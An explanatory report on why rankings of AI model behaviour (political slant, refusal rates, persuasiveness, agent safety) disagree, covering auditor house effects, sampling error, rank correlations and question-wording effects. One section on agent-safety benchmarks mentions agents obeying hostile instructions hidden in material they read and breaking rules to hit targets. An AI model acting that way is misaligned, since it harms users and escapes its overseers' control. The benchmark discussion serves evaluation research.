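# Evaluator house effects and wording sensitivity in rankings of AI model behaviour

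## How a ranking of model behaviour is made

A ranking of model behaviour orders AI language models by how they respond to questions, such as which way they lean politically, how much social bias they show or how often they decline to answer. Newspapers, universities, institutes and companies publish such rankings. An auditor is any person or organisation that tests models and publishes the results, and a third-party auditor is one independent of the models' developers. A model's rank depends partly on the model and partly on the auditor, who picks the questions and decides what counts as bias or as a refusal. Two auditors can therefore test the same models in the same week and publish different scores, and sometimes different rankings, without either making a mistake.

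In the United States, such measurements now bear on who can sell AI to the government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It limits federal agencies to buying large language models that satisfy two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily access them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

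The order contains no test of neutrality and no passing score, and neither does the guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that had to turn the order into instructions for agencies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lets an agency that wants more than the basic documents request the results and methods of a vendor's own bias evaluations, which might use pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that this leaves vendors to evaluate themselves and doesn't require independent testing. The General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, has since dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" language from its contract clause. But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new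 contracts*, reported that the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon kept closer to the order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, described a memo of 20 October 2026 with template contract language for applying the principles. A developer could thus receive one score from its own staff, another from a government tester and several more from outside auditors.

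### One test from start to finish

Suppose an institute wants to know how readily chatbots help with political writing. It plans to publish each model's refusal rate, the share of requests it judges the model to have declined. The institute and its figures are invented.

The staff first write 100 requests such as "Write a short speech in favour of a higher minimum wage", half for positions common on the left and half for positions common on the right. Another competent auditor might collect requests from real users or use an existing political questionnaire. The topics matter too, because a model that declines mostly on abortion will look cautious to an auditor who asks about abortion and forthcoming to one who asks about taxes and housing. The number of questions also matters. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of the political positions that tests assign to models, the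 economic axis came from only 18 questions and had a higher variance from test to test.

Next the staff decide what instructions, if any, to add to each request. They can send the request alone, add "Answer in one paragraph", or include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. An auditor might add nothing in order to imitate ordinary use, or dictate a format to make answers easier to compare. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that wording, language, answer format and the way of eliciting an answer can all change a model's measured position.

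Then they run the models. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a full speech one time and a refusal the next. The institute sends each request once. Another auditor might send each one ten times, or switch the randomness off. Switching it off gives more consistent answers, but it can hide the range of answers the model would otherwise give and make the result depend more on the exact prompt.

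A classifier then labels each answer. It may be a keyword rule that looks for phrases like "I can't help with", a trained model, a second language model acting as judge, or a human coder. The choice of classifier matters when an answer is neither a clear refusal nor clear help. For example, a model may write the speech and then add a paragraph of counterarguments, or offer a neutral summary of the debate instead of a speech. The institute counts the summary as a refusal, but another auditor could reasonably count it as help.

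A classifier also makes mistakes, and these can fall unevenly on the models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from safety testing, where the score is the share of harmful requests that a system carries out. Two systems each carry out exactly half. The judge labels 80% of the answers correctly for both systems, yet on average it scores one at 46% and the other at 60%. The reason lies in the type of error. If α is the true share, the expected score is

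(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

If α is one half, the example's numbers imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of real cases and wrongly flags 16% of the rest for one system, compared with 90% and 30% for the other. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, and the 14-point gap between them comes entirely from the judge.

The institute averages the labels by dividing the number of refusals by 100. An auditor who runs each request repeatedly could count it as refused if the model declined every time, most of the time or at least once. These rules can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an outcome with a 1% chance on each try will occur at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

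Last, the staff sort the models. Model X declined 30 requests and model Y declined 20, so X ranks above Y for refusals. Sorting also involves a choice, because an auditor can list two models that are one point apart as first and second or as a tie.

Official guidance settles little of this so far. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations or interpret the results, and it excludes refusal testing.

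### House effects, sampling error and different quantities

Pollsters have long had the same problem, which they call a house effect. This is a systematic difference, beyond chance error, between the results of one polling firm (the "house") and those of others measuring the same thing. The term applies directly to auditors. Political Arithmetik's *how pollsters affect poll results* (2008), a blog post on the Obama–McCain race, gives the treatment of undecided voters as an example. Some firms press them for an answer, and the firms that don't report lower support for both candidates. Across the firms in that race, the estimated effects on Obama's lead ranged from just over +4 points to just under −3, relative to the trend in all the polls.

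The post warns against calling these effects bias. Democracy Corps, a poll by a Democratic firm, was about a point worse for Obama than the trend. The firm was interviewing likely voters, who tend to be somewhat more Republican than registered voters or adults in general. House effects also tend to last because polling companies settle on a set of procedures for commercial reasons, as Jackman (2005) points out in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*. Similarly, an auditor who keeps the same prompts and classifier from one edition of a ranking to the next is likely to repeat any tilt. Statisticians can estimate a pollster's tilt by comparing its results with a trend or with the election outcome.

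Sampling error is something else. It is the chance variation that arises because the auditor asked only some of the possible questions, and each only a few times. For a share p from n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin is about 9 points either way for model X, at 30% on 100 requests, and about 8 for model Y, at 20%. The gap between them has a margin of roughly 12 points if each model got its own sample of requests, so a 10-point lead could be luck. Giving both models the same requests usually narrows the margin. Detecting small gaps takes very large samples. Jackman estimates that polls need around 65,000 respondents each for a 95% chance of detecting a one-point change in support.

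With 1,000 requests, the institute's margins would fall below 3 points. Any house effect would remain, because the same classifier would label the extra 900 answers using the same definition of a refusal. Pooling results from several auditors does not necessarily help either. If they all err in the same direction, the combined figure is more precise but still wrong, as Jackman notes of polls.

Sometimes two results differ because the auditors measured different things. Political Arithmetik makes this point about samples of adults, registered voters and likely voters, where the right choice depends on what the pollster wants to estimate. The problem is worse in tests of political lean. One auditor forces a model to tick "agree" or "disagree" to learn which option it picks when it cannot abstain. Another asks for one-sided essays and checks whether the model argues as well for the right as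 for the left. A third shows answers to readers and records how slanted they seem. A model could tick mostly left-wing boxes, write equally good essays for both sides and strike most readers as neutral without any of these results contradicting the others.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the published number an estimate and the quantity it is meant to measure the estimand. Comparing estimates makes sense only if the estimands are comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Adding more patients would not fix this flaw. In practice, it can be hard to tell a house effect from a difference in estimands. Two auditors who both publish a "refusal rate" but disagree about how to count neutral summaries are arguably measuring different things.

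### When the levels change and when the order changes

A house effect does not always change a ranking. The table shows results from the institute (auditor A) and two possible sets of results from another auditor (B). We assume both auditors asked enough questions to make sampling error negligible.

| | Model X | Model Y | Shift from A for X | Shift from A for Y | Refuses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
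| Auditor A | 30 | 20 | – | – | X |
| Auditor B, even effect | 50 | 40 | +20 | +20 | X |
| Auditor B, uneven effect | 35 | 40 | +5 | +20 | Y |

B scores the models at 50 and 40, and its effect adds 20 points to both scores. A reader therefore can't tell whether X refuses 30% or 50% of the time, but can still tell which model refuses more, because the 20 points cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

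If B's figures are 35 for X and 40 for Y, the order changes. B still finds more refusals than A does, by 12.5 points on average, but the difference is 7.5 points smaller than that for X and 7.5 points larger for Y. These deviations are the model-by-auditor interaction, the part of an auditor's effect that differs from model to model. The interaction could easily arise if the auditors classify speeches with added counterarguments differently. Suppose A counts such a speech as help, B counts it as a refusal, and they agree on everything else. If X adds counterarguments in 5% of its answers and Y in 20%, B will get 35 and 40.

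A rank reversal occurs when two models change order depending on how they are measured. The two shifts in the bottom row differ by 15 points, which is more than the 10-point gap that A found, so the order flips. An interaction does not always cause a reversal. If B had scored the models at 45 and 40, the shifts would have differed by 10 − 5 = 5 points, and X would have kept a smaller lead. Models with close scores are therefore the most likely to change places.

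The idea comes from an older branch of measurement theory, which deals with people who perform several tasks in front of several raters. In the worked example in *Generalizability theory and example*, the interaction between people and raters is zero, so the raters ordered people similarly. The interaction between people and tasks is large (0.493), so the order of the people differed considerably from task to task. These interactions can be interpreted the same way when models replace the people and auditors replace the raters or tasks.

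*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines tests that force a model to choose between two options. It compares two Anthropic models, Opus and Haiku, on how concentrated their choices were. On moral dilemmas, Opus scored 0.34 and Haiku 0.77. On eight questions of taste, such as a name for a café, the scores fell to 0.03 and 0.53. Opus's score fell by 0.31 and Haiku's by 0.24, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the models, and Opus stayed below Haiku. Two models and eight questions prove little about rankings in general, and according to the study, a broader claim would need many models and several domains.

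### Rank correlation

When two rankings cover more than two models, a rank correlation is a useful single number for how well they agree. It runs from 1, for identical orders, to −1, for exactly opposite ones.

Kendall's tau works by pairs. Take every possible pair of models, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total. Five models make ten pairs. If two neighbours swap places, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rho works with positions. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' ranks in one list and their ranks in the other, and without ties it equals

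1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places a model has moved and n is the number of models. Squaring d makes long jumps expensive. The swap of two neighbours gives a rho of 0.9. If the top model drops to the bottom instead and the other four each move up one, tau falls to 0.2 and rho to 0.

Both measures ignore the level of the scores, so auditors A and B agree perfectly by either one when B scores the models at 50 and 40. The measures also ignore the size of the gaps, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers either measure by the same amount whether they are a tenth of a point or 30 points apart.

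Tau can stay high even when models' scores change considerably. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), eight models took the same agreement test under five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by between 5 and 14 percentage points. For four of the wordings, tau against an aggregate ranking still stayed between 0.929 and 0.982. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a single reversed pair would give a tau of 0.929. The ranking under the remaining wording matched the aggregate less closely. Most changes in rank were in the middle of the table. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, ranked first under all five wordings, while Anthropic's Claude ranged from third to sixth.

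## How far published rankings disagree

Between spring 2025 and autumn 2026, several groups compared the political slant of leading models. They tested models from many of the same developers but often ranked those developers differently.

### Rankings of political slant

Andrew Hall of Stanford, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford ranked models by how readers perceived their answers. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and school vouchers. 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. They made 180,126 of these evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

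Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a leftward slant four times that of Google's models, the least slanted. Models from xAI, which advertises unbiased output, ranked second most slanted. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in models from seven of the eight companies.

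The same team repeated the test on models available by late summer 2025, and xAI's Grok now ranked furthest left. Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Google's Gemini was the only major model that readers did not find noticeably left-leaning.

For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, which sells software for testing models, gave four models 2,500 political statements and told them to agree or disagree with each in one sentence, without hedging. A language model, rather than human readers, then scored each response from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.745, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.718, Grok 4 0.655 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 0.646, so all four were left of the midpoint.

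Average scores don't show how often each model took extreme positions, which varied widely. Grok gave strongly left or strongly right answers to 67.9% of the statements, the most of any model, and these partly cancelled out in its average. GPT-4.1 did so for only 30.8%, the lowest share. An auditor who used the same answers but ranked the four models by how often they took extreme positions would therefore have called GPT-4.1 the most moderate.

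Grok and Claude are also too close to separate, with a gap of only 0.009 in Promptfoo's main ranking. When Promptfoo had each of the four models judge all the answers, Grok's average ran from 0.628 with Claude as judge to 0.685 with GPT-4.1, a range about six times that gap. Promptfoo said GPT-4.1 favoured itself, because it scored its own answers at 0.768 and the other judges scored them at 0.738. But GPT-4.1 scored every model's answers further left, by about 0.037 on average, so it did not favour its own, and the difference looks like an even house effect. It is unclear which judge produced the main ranking, because the write-up names GPT-4o in one passage and GPT-4.1 in another, and the sample configuration lists GPT-5.

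Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests six models with paired prompts. Anthropic tested its own models alongside its competitors', so the ranking is not a third-party audit. One prompt might ask the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other that the act weakens it. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. Harvey (2025), in *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?*, gives the scores from 1,350 pairs on 150 topics: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

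These scores don't show which side a model favours, so a model that always wrote better essays for the right would score as badly as one that always wrote better essays for the left. The order also depends on which of the test's three measures is used. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, slightly more than Sonnet 4.5 at 28%. Hall objected in Free Systems that developers should not grade themselves, and added that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The main grader was Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being ranked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check with GPT-5 as grader, which differed most on Llama 4.

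In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied AI writing assistance ahead of Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They combined each of 107 policy proposals, most from popular online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a press release. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and a hostile version, making 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five grades of support or opposition, plus refusals. The researchers had not yet finished checking its labels against those of human coders.

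On neutral prompts, OpenAI's GPT mostly wrote balanced text for 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so for only 9, and mostly wrote purely supportive text for 50. Supporting many proposals doesn't place a model on the left or right, because some of the proposals are left-wing and others right-wing. To compare the models' politics, the researchers scored each model on each proposal from −2 (opposed) to +2 (supportive) and correlated the scores. Grok's average correlation with the other five models was 0.627, while every other model averaged between 0.77 and 0.83. Grok was much more supportive than the rest of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03). It was also more supportive of repealing the country's Gender Recognition Act, and it opposed a third legal gender, which the others on average supported.

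GPT's scores were also the furthest from the other models' in absolute terms, mainly because they stayed near zero. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The scale also compresses these differences. The voter guides code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would still be between 1 and 2 points from every party.

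The starkest result came from Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. On 21 October 2026, it asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and the two agreed in less than 10% of races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026).

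林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, analysed Convovo's published data. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times, for 1,437 answers per model. GPT declined 313 times and chose the Democrat in 1,082 (97%) of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate. Grok declined 375 times and chose the Republican in 952 (92%) of 1,038. These percentages exclude refusals, and as shares of all answers they fall to 75% and 66%. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents the 92% as a share of races.

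Grok's preference also depended on the set-up. Convovo later switched off web search and put the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok then declined all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. As 林 points out, this version changed two things at once, so it can't show which mattered.

Convovo queried the models through the developer interface. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI argued that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A Princeton study of 160 users in the last days of the campaign supports OpenAI on that narrow point. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

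### Why the rankings cannot be subtracted from one another

The table shows which developers ranked most and least slanted in each test. Convovo compared only two models, so its entry in the last column is the other one.

| Test | What counts as slant | Most slanted | Least slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab, May 2025 | Lean that readers perceive | OpenAI | Google |
| Free Systems, late summer 2025 | Lean that readers perceive | xAI | Google |
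| Promptfoo, 2025 | Average lean of one-sentence opinions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Unequal help for opposing sides | Meta | Google |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July–August 2026 | Number of proposals with mostly one-sided text | xAI | OpenAI |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Party of the recommended candidate | OpenAI (97% Democratic) | xAI (92% Republican) |

OpenAI appears at both ends of the table. Google ranks well in three rows, though Promptfoo placed Gemini second furthest left. Other published tests could be added. For example, a Washington Post test reported by The Decoder placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 furthest left, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods into one ranking.

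It would be tempting to treat each row as a pollster and read the disagreements as house effects. But most of these auditors were not measuring the same thing, and the difference between any two rows has several parts:

difference in results = change in the models + difference in what the tests measure + house effects + chance.

The table gives only the total. To work out the house effects, a reader would need to know the other parts or have a reason to think they are zero.

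The models certainly changed between rankings. "OpenAI" stands for GPT-4.1 in Promptfoo's row, GPT-5 in Anthropic's and GPT-6.1 Sol in Convovo's. The two rows of reader ratings come from one team that used the same basic method, yet first place passed from OpenAI to xAI within months, as new versions came out. A model can also change while keeping the same name. The New York Times repeatedly put questions from an ideology survey to Grok in 2025. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). Two auditors who tested "Grok" a few weeks apart could have disagreed for that reason alone. A test with many economic questions would also have shown a bigger move to the right than one about abortion and discrimination.

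Results also depend on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that every model leaned towards the Democrats in a similar study set in the United States. The Swedish test, which had eight parties and different issues, gave a less clear-cut result.

Rankings can disagree even when they cover the same model versions. Promptfoo and Anthropic both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Promptfoo placed Gemini 0.063 further left on its scale, while Anthropic found the two practically equal. Both results can be right, since Promptfoo's test requires models to give opinions and Anthropic's compares their essays. To find out how much the questions and the scoring each contribute to the disagreement, an auditor would have to score the responses to both sets of questions with both methods.

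### Nine persuasion tests on fifteen models

A cleaner comparison runs several tests on the same models at the same time. The table contains no such comparison, but researchers have made one for persuasion. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods of measuring how persuasive a model is and ran them on the same fifteen models. The same model played the person to be persuaded in every method that needed one, and another was the judge throughout. The tasks still varied widely. One had the model rewrite a text to make it more convincing, another had it urge a simulated person to eat less meat, and a third had it argue for a false claim.

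No two methods gave the same ranking, and seven different models came first on at least one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. Eight of the nine methods met the study's standard of reliability, and the average Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.25. The two most similar rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The average is uncertain because there were only fifteen models (95% interval 0.00 to 0.50), but even 0.50 would be well short of close agreement.

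Most methods put the weakest models near the bottom, which accounted for much of their agreement. The average correlation between methods was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines, nearly all of them smaller, and 0.00 among the five larger models that they accessed through developers' APIs. The choice of method would therefore matter most for the capable models, which are the main concern of safety rules.

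Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The study scores a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody, so a model that refuses only some tasks drops in some rankings and keeps its place in the rest. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the increase came from one combination of model and method, in which Claude Fable 5.1 had refused every time.

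That calculation covers only open refusals. In the task about false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the claim instead of defending it. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that either refused the task or corrected the claim ranged from 12% to 84%. This share largely determined the ranking, and its correlation with a model's score was −0.81. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued for the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the method's average correlation with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

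A low score on such a task can mean that a model is bad at persuading or that it won't do what the task demands. A buyer who wants a model that refuses to mislead people would read the ranking differently from a regulator who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards. General ability also influences the rankings. Five of the eight reliable methods ranked the models much as tests of knowledge and instruction-following do, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. After the researchers controlled for general ability, the average correlation between methods fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

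### Four agent-safety benchmarks on twelve models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement. The researchers tested twelve agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or running software, on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to hit a target.

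With four rankings, a single number for overall agreement is handy. Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, works by adding up each model's ranks. If m benchmarks rank n models, let S be the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. Then, without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

If all the benchmarks agree, the top model ranks first on every one and the bottom model ranks last, so the rank totals are as spread out as possible and Kendall's W is 1. W is 0 if every model has the same total, with high ranks on some benchmarks offsetting low ranks on others. Unrelated rankings usually give a W above 0 because some models get more good or bad ranks by chance. For m unrelated rankings, the expected W is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks.

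Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, for the eleven models that completed all four benchmarks. For m rankings without ties, the average Spearman correlation between rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so a W of 0.10 corresponds to about −0.2. However, ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, and the exact value of W depends on how one ranks them. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing their average rank, gives between 0.15 and 0.20, which is still below the average for unrelated rankings.

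Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the eleven models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench but tied with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the worst on AgentDojo. A developer could truthfully advertise any of these models as one of the safest by choosing the right benchmark.

### Error or different quantities

Low agreement between tests can come from chance. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked for this by splitting each method's items into random halves and comparing the scores. A test with a lot of chance error will contradict itself. They then estimated how closely two methods, a and b, would agree without such error:

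corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of a × reliability of b).

The eight reliable methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, so the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. That is still far below 0.7, which the researchers had taken as a reasonable threshold for methods that measure the same quality. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues report similar evidence for AgentDojo, which sets its tasks in several simulated workplaces. Kendall's tau between the rankings in four of these workplaces was between 0.76 and 0.92, so AgentDojo's rankings are fairly consistent with each other, even though they differ from those of the other benchmarks.

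Rankings may still disagree consistently because the tests measure different qualities, or because an auditor's effect on scores varies by model (a model-by-auditor interaction). The correlations alone can't separate these explanations, but changing one part of a test can.

When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the judge, two of the three rankings they checked barely changed (correlations of at least 0.97), while the third changed more (0.73). Without a limit on message length, the ranking from the ninth method, which had failed the reliability standard, had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original. Message length is not part of persuasiveness, so this looks like an artefact of the set-up. In the test about eating less meat, the rankings for two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, had a correlation of −0.30. It is less clear whether this is also an artefact. Persuading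 a stubborn person may be a separate skill, or the simulation may be a poor guide to persuading either kind of person.

Other results better fit the idea that the methods measure different qualities. Agreement was moderate (0.56) among the five methods that prompt for honest argument, but almost absent (0.03) among the three that prompt for manipulation. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods and none remained significant after correction.

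Li and colleagues conclude that their benchmarks capture independent dimensions of safety. This is plausible for AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, because refusing a harmful request differs from obeying rules under pressure. Their study is less informative about whether two tests of the same risk would agree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent should allow that comparison, but nearly all the models score zero on InjecAgent, so it can hardly rank them.

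## Question wording and answer instructions

Decades before there were language models to test, survey researchers worked out how to change only the wording of a question.

### Split-ballot experiments on people

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers divide a sample at random and give each half a different wording of the same question. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, a CBS News column, Frankovic mentions that an interviewer can alternate between the versions or flip a coin, and that a telephone pollster can go by whether the last digit of the phone number is odd or even.

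Without random assignment, one wording might go mostly to older people and the other to younger people, and a gap in the answers could then come from age. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, calls this kind of difference between groups a confound. Random halves have roughly the same mix of ages, parties and other traits, including ones nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than sampling error can explain, the wording caused the difference.

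Donald Rugg published the classic example of a wording effect in 1941. He asked half of his sample "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing the speeches is logically the same as forbidding them, but 75% of people would not allow them, while only 54% would forbid them. A pollster who used only one wording would therefore have reported either a large majority against such speeches or a slim one, depending on the verb.

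According to Macmillan's textbook feature *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites the related explanation that people need stronger reasons to endorse a ban. Someone who mildly objects to the speeches may therefore decline both to allow and to forbid them.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser confirmed the asymmetry in the 1970s. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has since appeared in 36 samples from ten countries. The asymmetry doesn't affect every question. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 19% of people said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, and 32% said it should not allow them. The same survey found almost no difference for a speech by an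 admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic says that double-digit effects are the exception, and that CBS found none when it tried different versions of politicians' names.

In another experiment, in 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about a person who wants to give a speech against churches and religion. 65.8% said yes when asked whether the person should "be allowed to speak", and 71.7% said yes when the wording was "be allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this test with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers argue that the word "freedom" raises support only where people particularly value freedom.

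Adding "the freedom" could therefore change how the 11 countries rank on tolerance, just as a wording that affects only some AI models can change how the models rank.

The largest of the classic effects comes from replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" in a question about government spending. Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* reports a 1984 experiment in which 24.6% of Americans said the country spent too little when asked with the first wording, and 64.0% when asked with the second. In 1985 the figures were 19.3% and 64.7%. Each version in 1984 went to more than 400 people, so the margin of error on the 39-point gap was about 6 points. Smith found a similar gap, averaging 39 points, across surveys by several organisations.

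Smith then looked at what kinds of people gave each answer. Racial attitudes were about equally related to both versions, so they don't explain the gap. But in 1984, people who opposed spending on welfare tended to find their taxes too high, while people who opposed spending on the poor were slightly less likely to. Smith concluded that "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy as well as need. The two wordings therefore measure overlapping but different attitudes, and neither percentage is the true level of support. Smith did think the "poor" version was the better measure of support for the welfare state, because it was more strongly related to other questions about redistribution and entitlements in 18 of 21 comparisons. Comparing wordings against related questions is a more useful way to choose between them than asking which one sounds more neutral.

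### Giving one model every wording

Krosnick advises against asking each person both versions, although this could avoid the need for two groups. People remember their first answer and want to stay consistent with it. They may also assume that nobody would ask the same thing twice, and look for a difference in meaning that the researcher didn't intend. Krosnick cites evidence that 20 minutes between the two questions may be enough, but doubts that this holds for every topic.

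An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In a 1948 experiment described by Silber and colleagues, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist news reporters, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters.

A language model has none of these problems if the auditor starts a new conversation for every question and switches off any memory feature, because the model then has no access to its earlier answers. The auditor can put every question to the same model in both wordings, and a difference between the two sets of answers can't be due to different respondents or different questions.

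Asking a model the same questions in both wordings also lets researchers count how many answers change. In a split ballot, each person sees only one wording, so researchers can't tell who would have switched, and switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two wordings, and the change of wording turns 60 yeses into noes and 50 noes into yeses. Its overall score moves by only 1 percentage point, although 11% of its answers have changed.

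A model's answers vary by chance, so an auditor comparing two wordings has to run each one more than once to learn how many answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. The auditor should also run both wordings in the same period, in case the developer updates the model in between.

Unlike a survey of a thousand people, which can represent a whole country, a thousand answers from GPT-5.5 represent only that model. A wording effect found in one model may be absent in another, just as the word "freedom" had no effect in six of the 11 countries. An auditor therefore has to run the experiment on every model in a ranking to find out whether wording changes the order.

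### The Washington Post test

Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published by the Washington Post in June 2026, tested six models on the 30 political questions that Hall, Westwood and Grimmer had written for their study of readers' perceptions. In a system prompt, the Post instructed the models to write no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, not mention the prompt's details and not give "the essay" a title. The original study used the same prompt but allowed longer answers.

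Schaul checked the answers by hand for phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, and labelled each answer left-only, right-only or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, label those answers. Its labels matched Schaul's in 98% of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable from run to run.

GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 80% of the questions. The chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the other models' shares:

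- DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70%
- Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, 50%
- Claude Opus 4.8, 43%
- Grok 4.3, 40%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7%

Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. Claude gave 13 left-only answers and Grok gave 12, so one different answer would have tied them.

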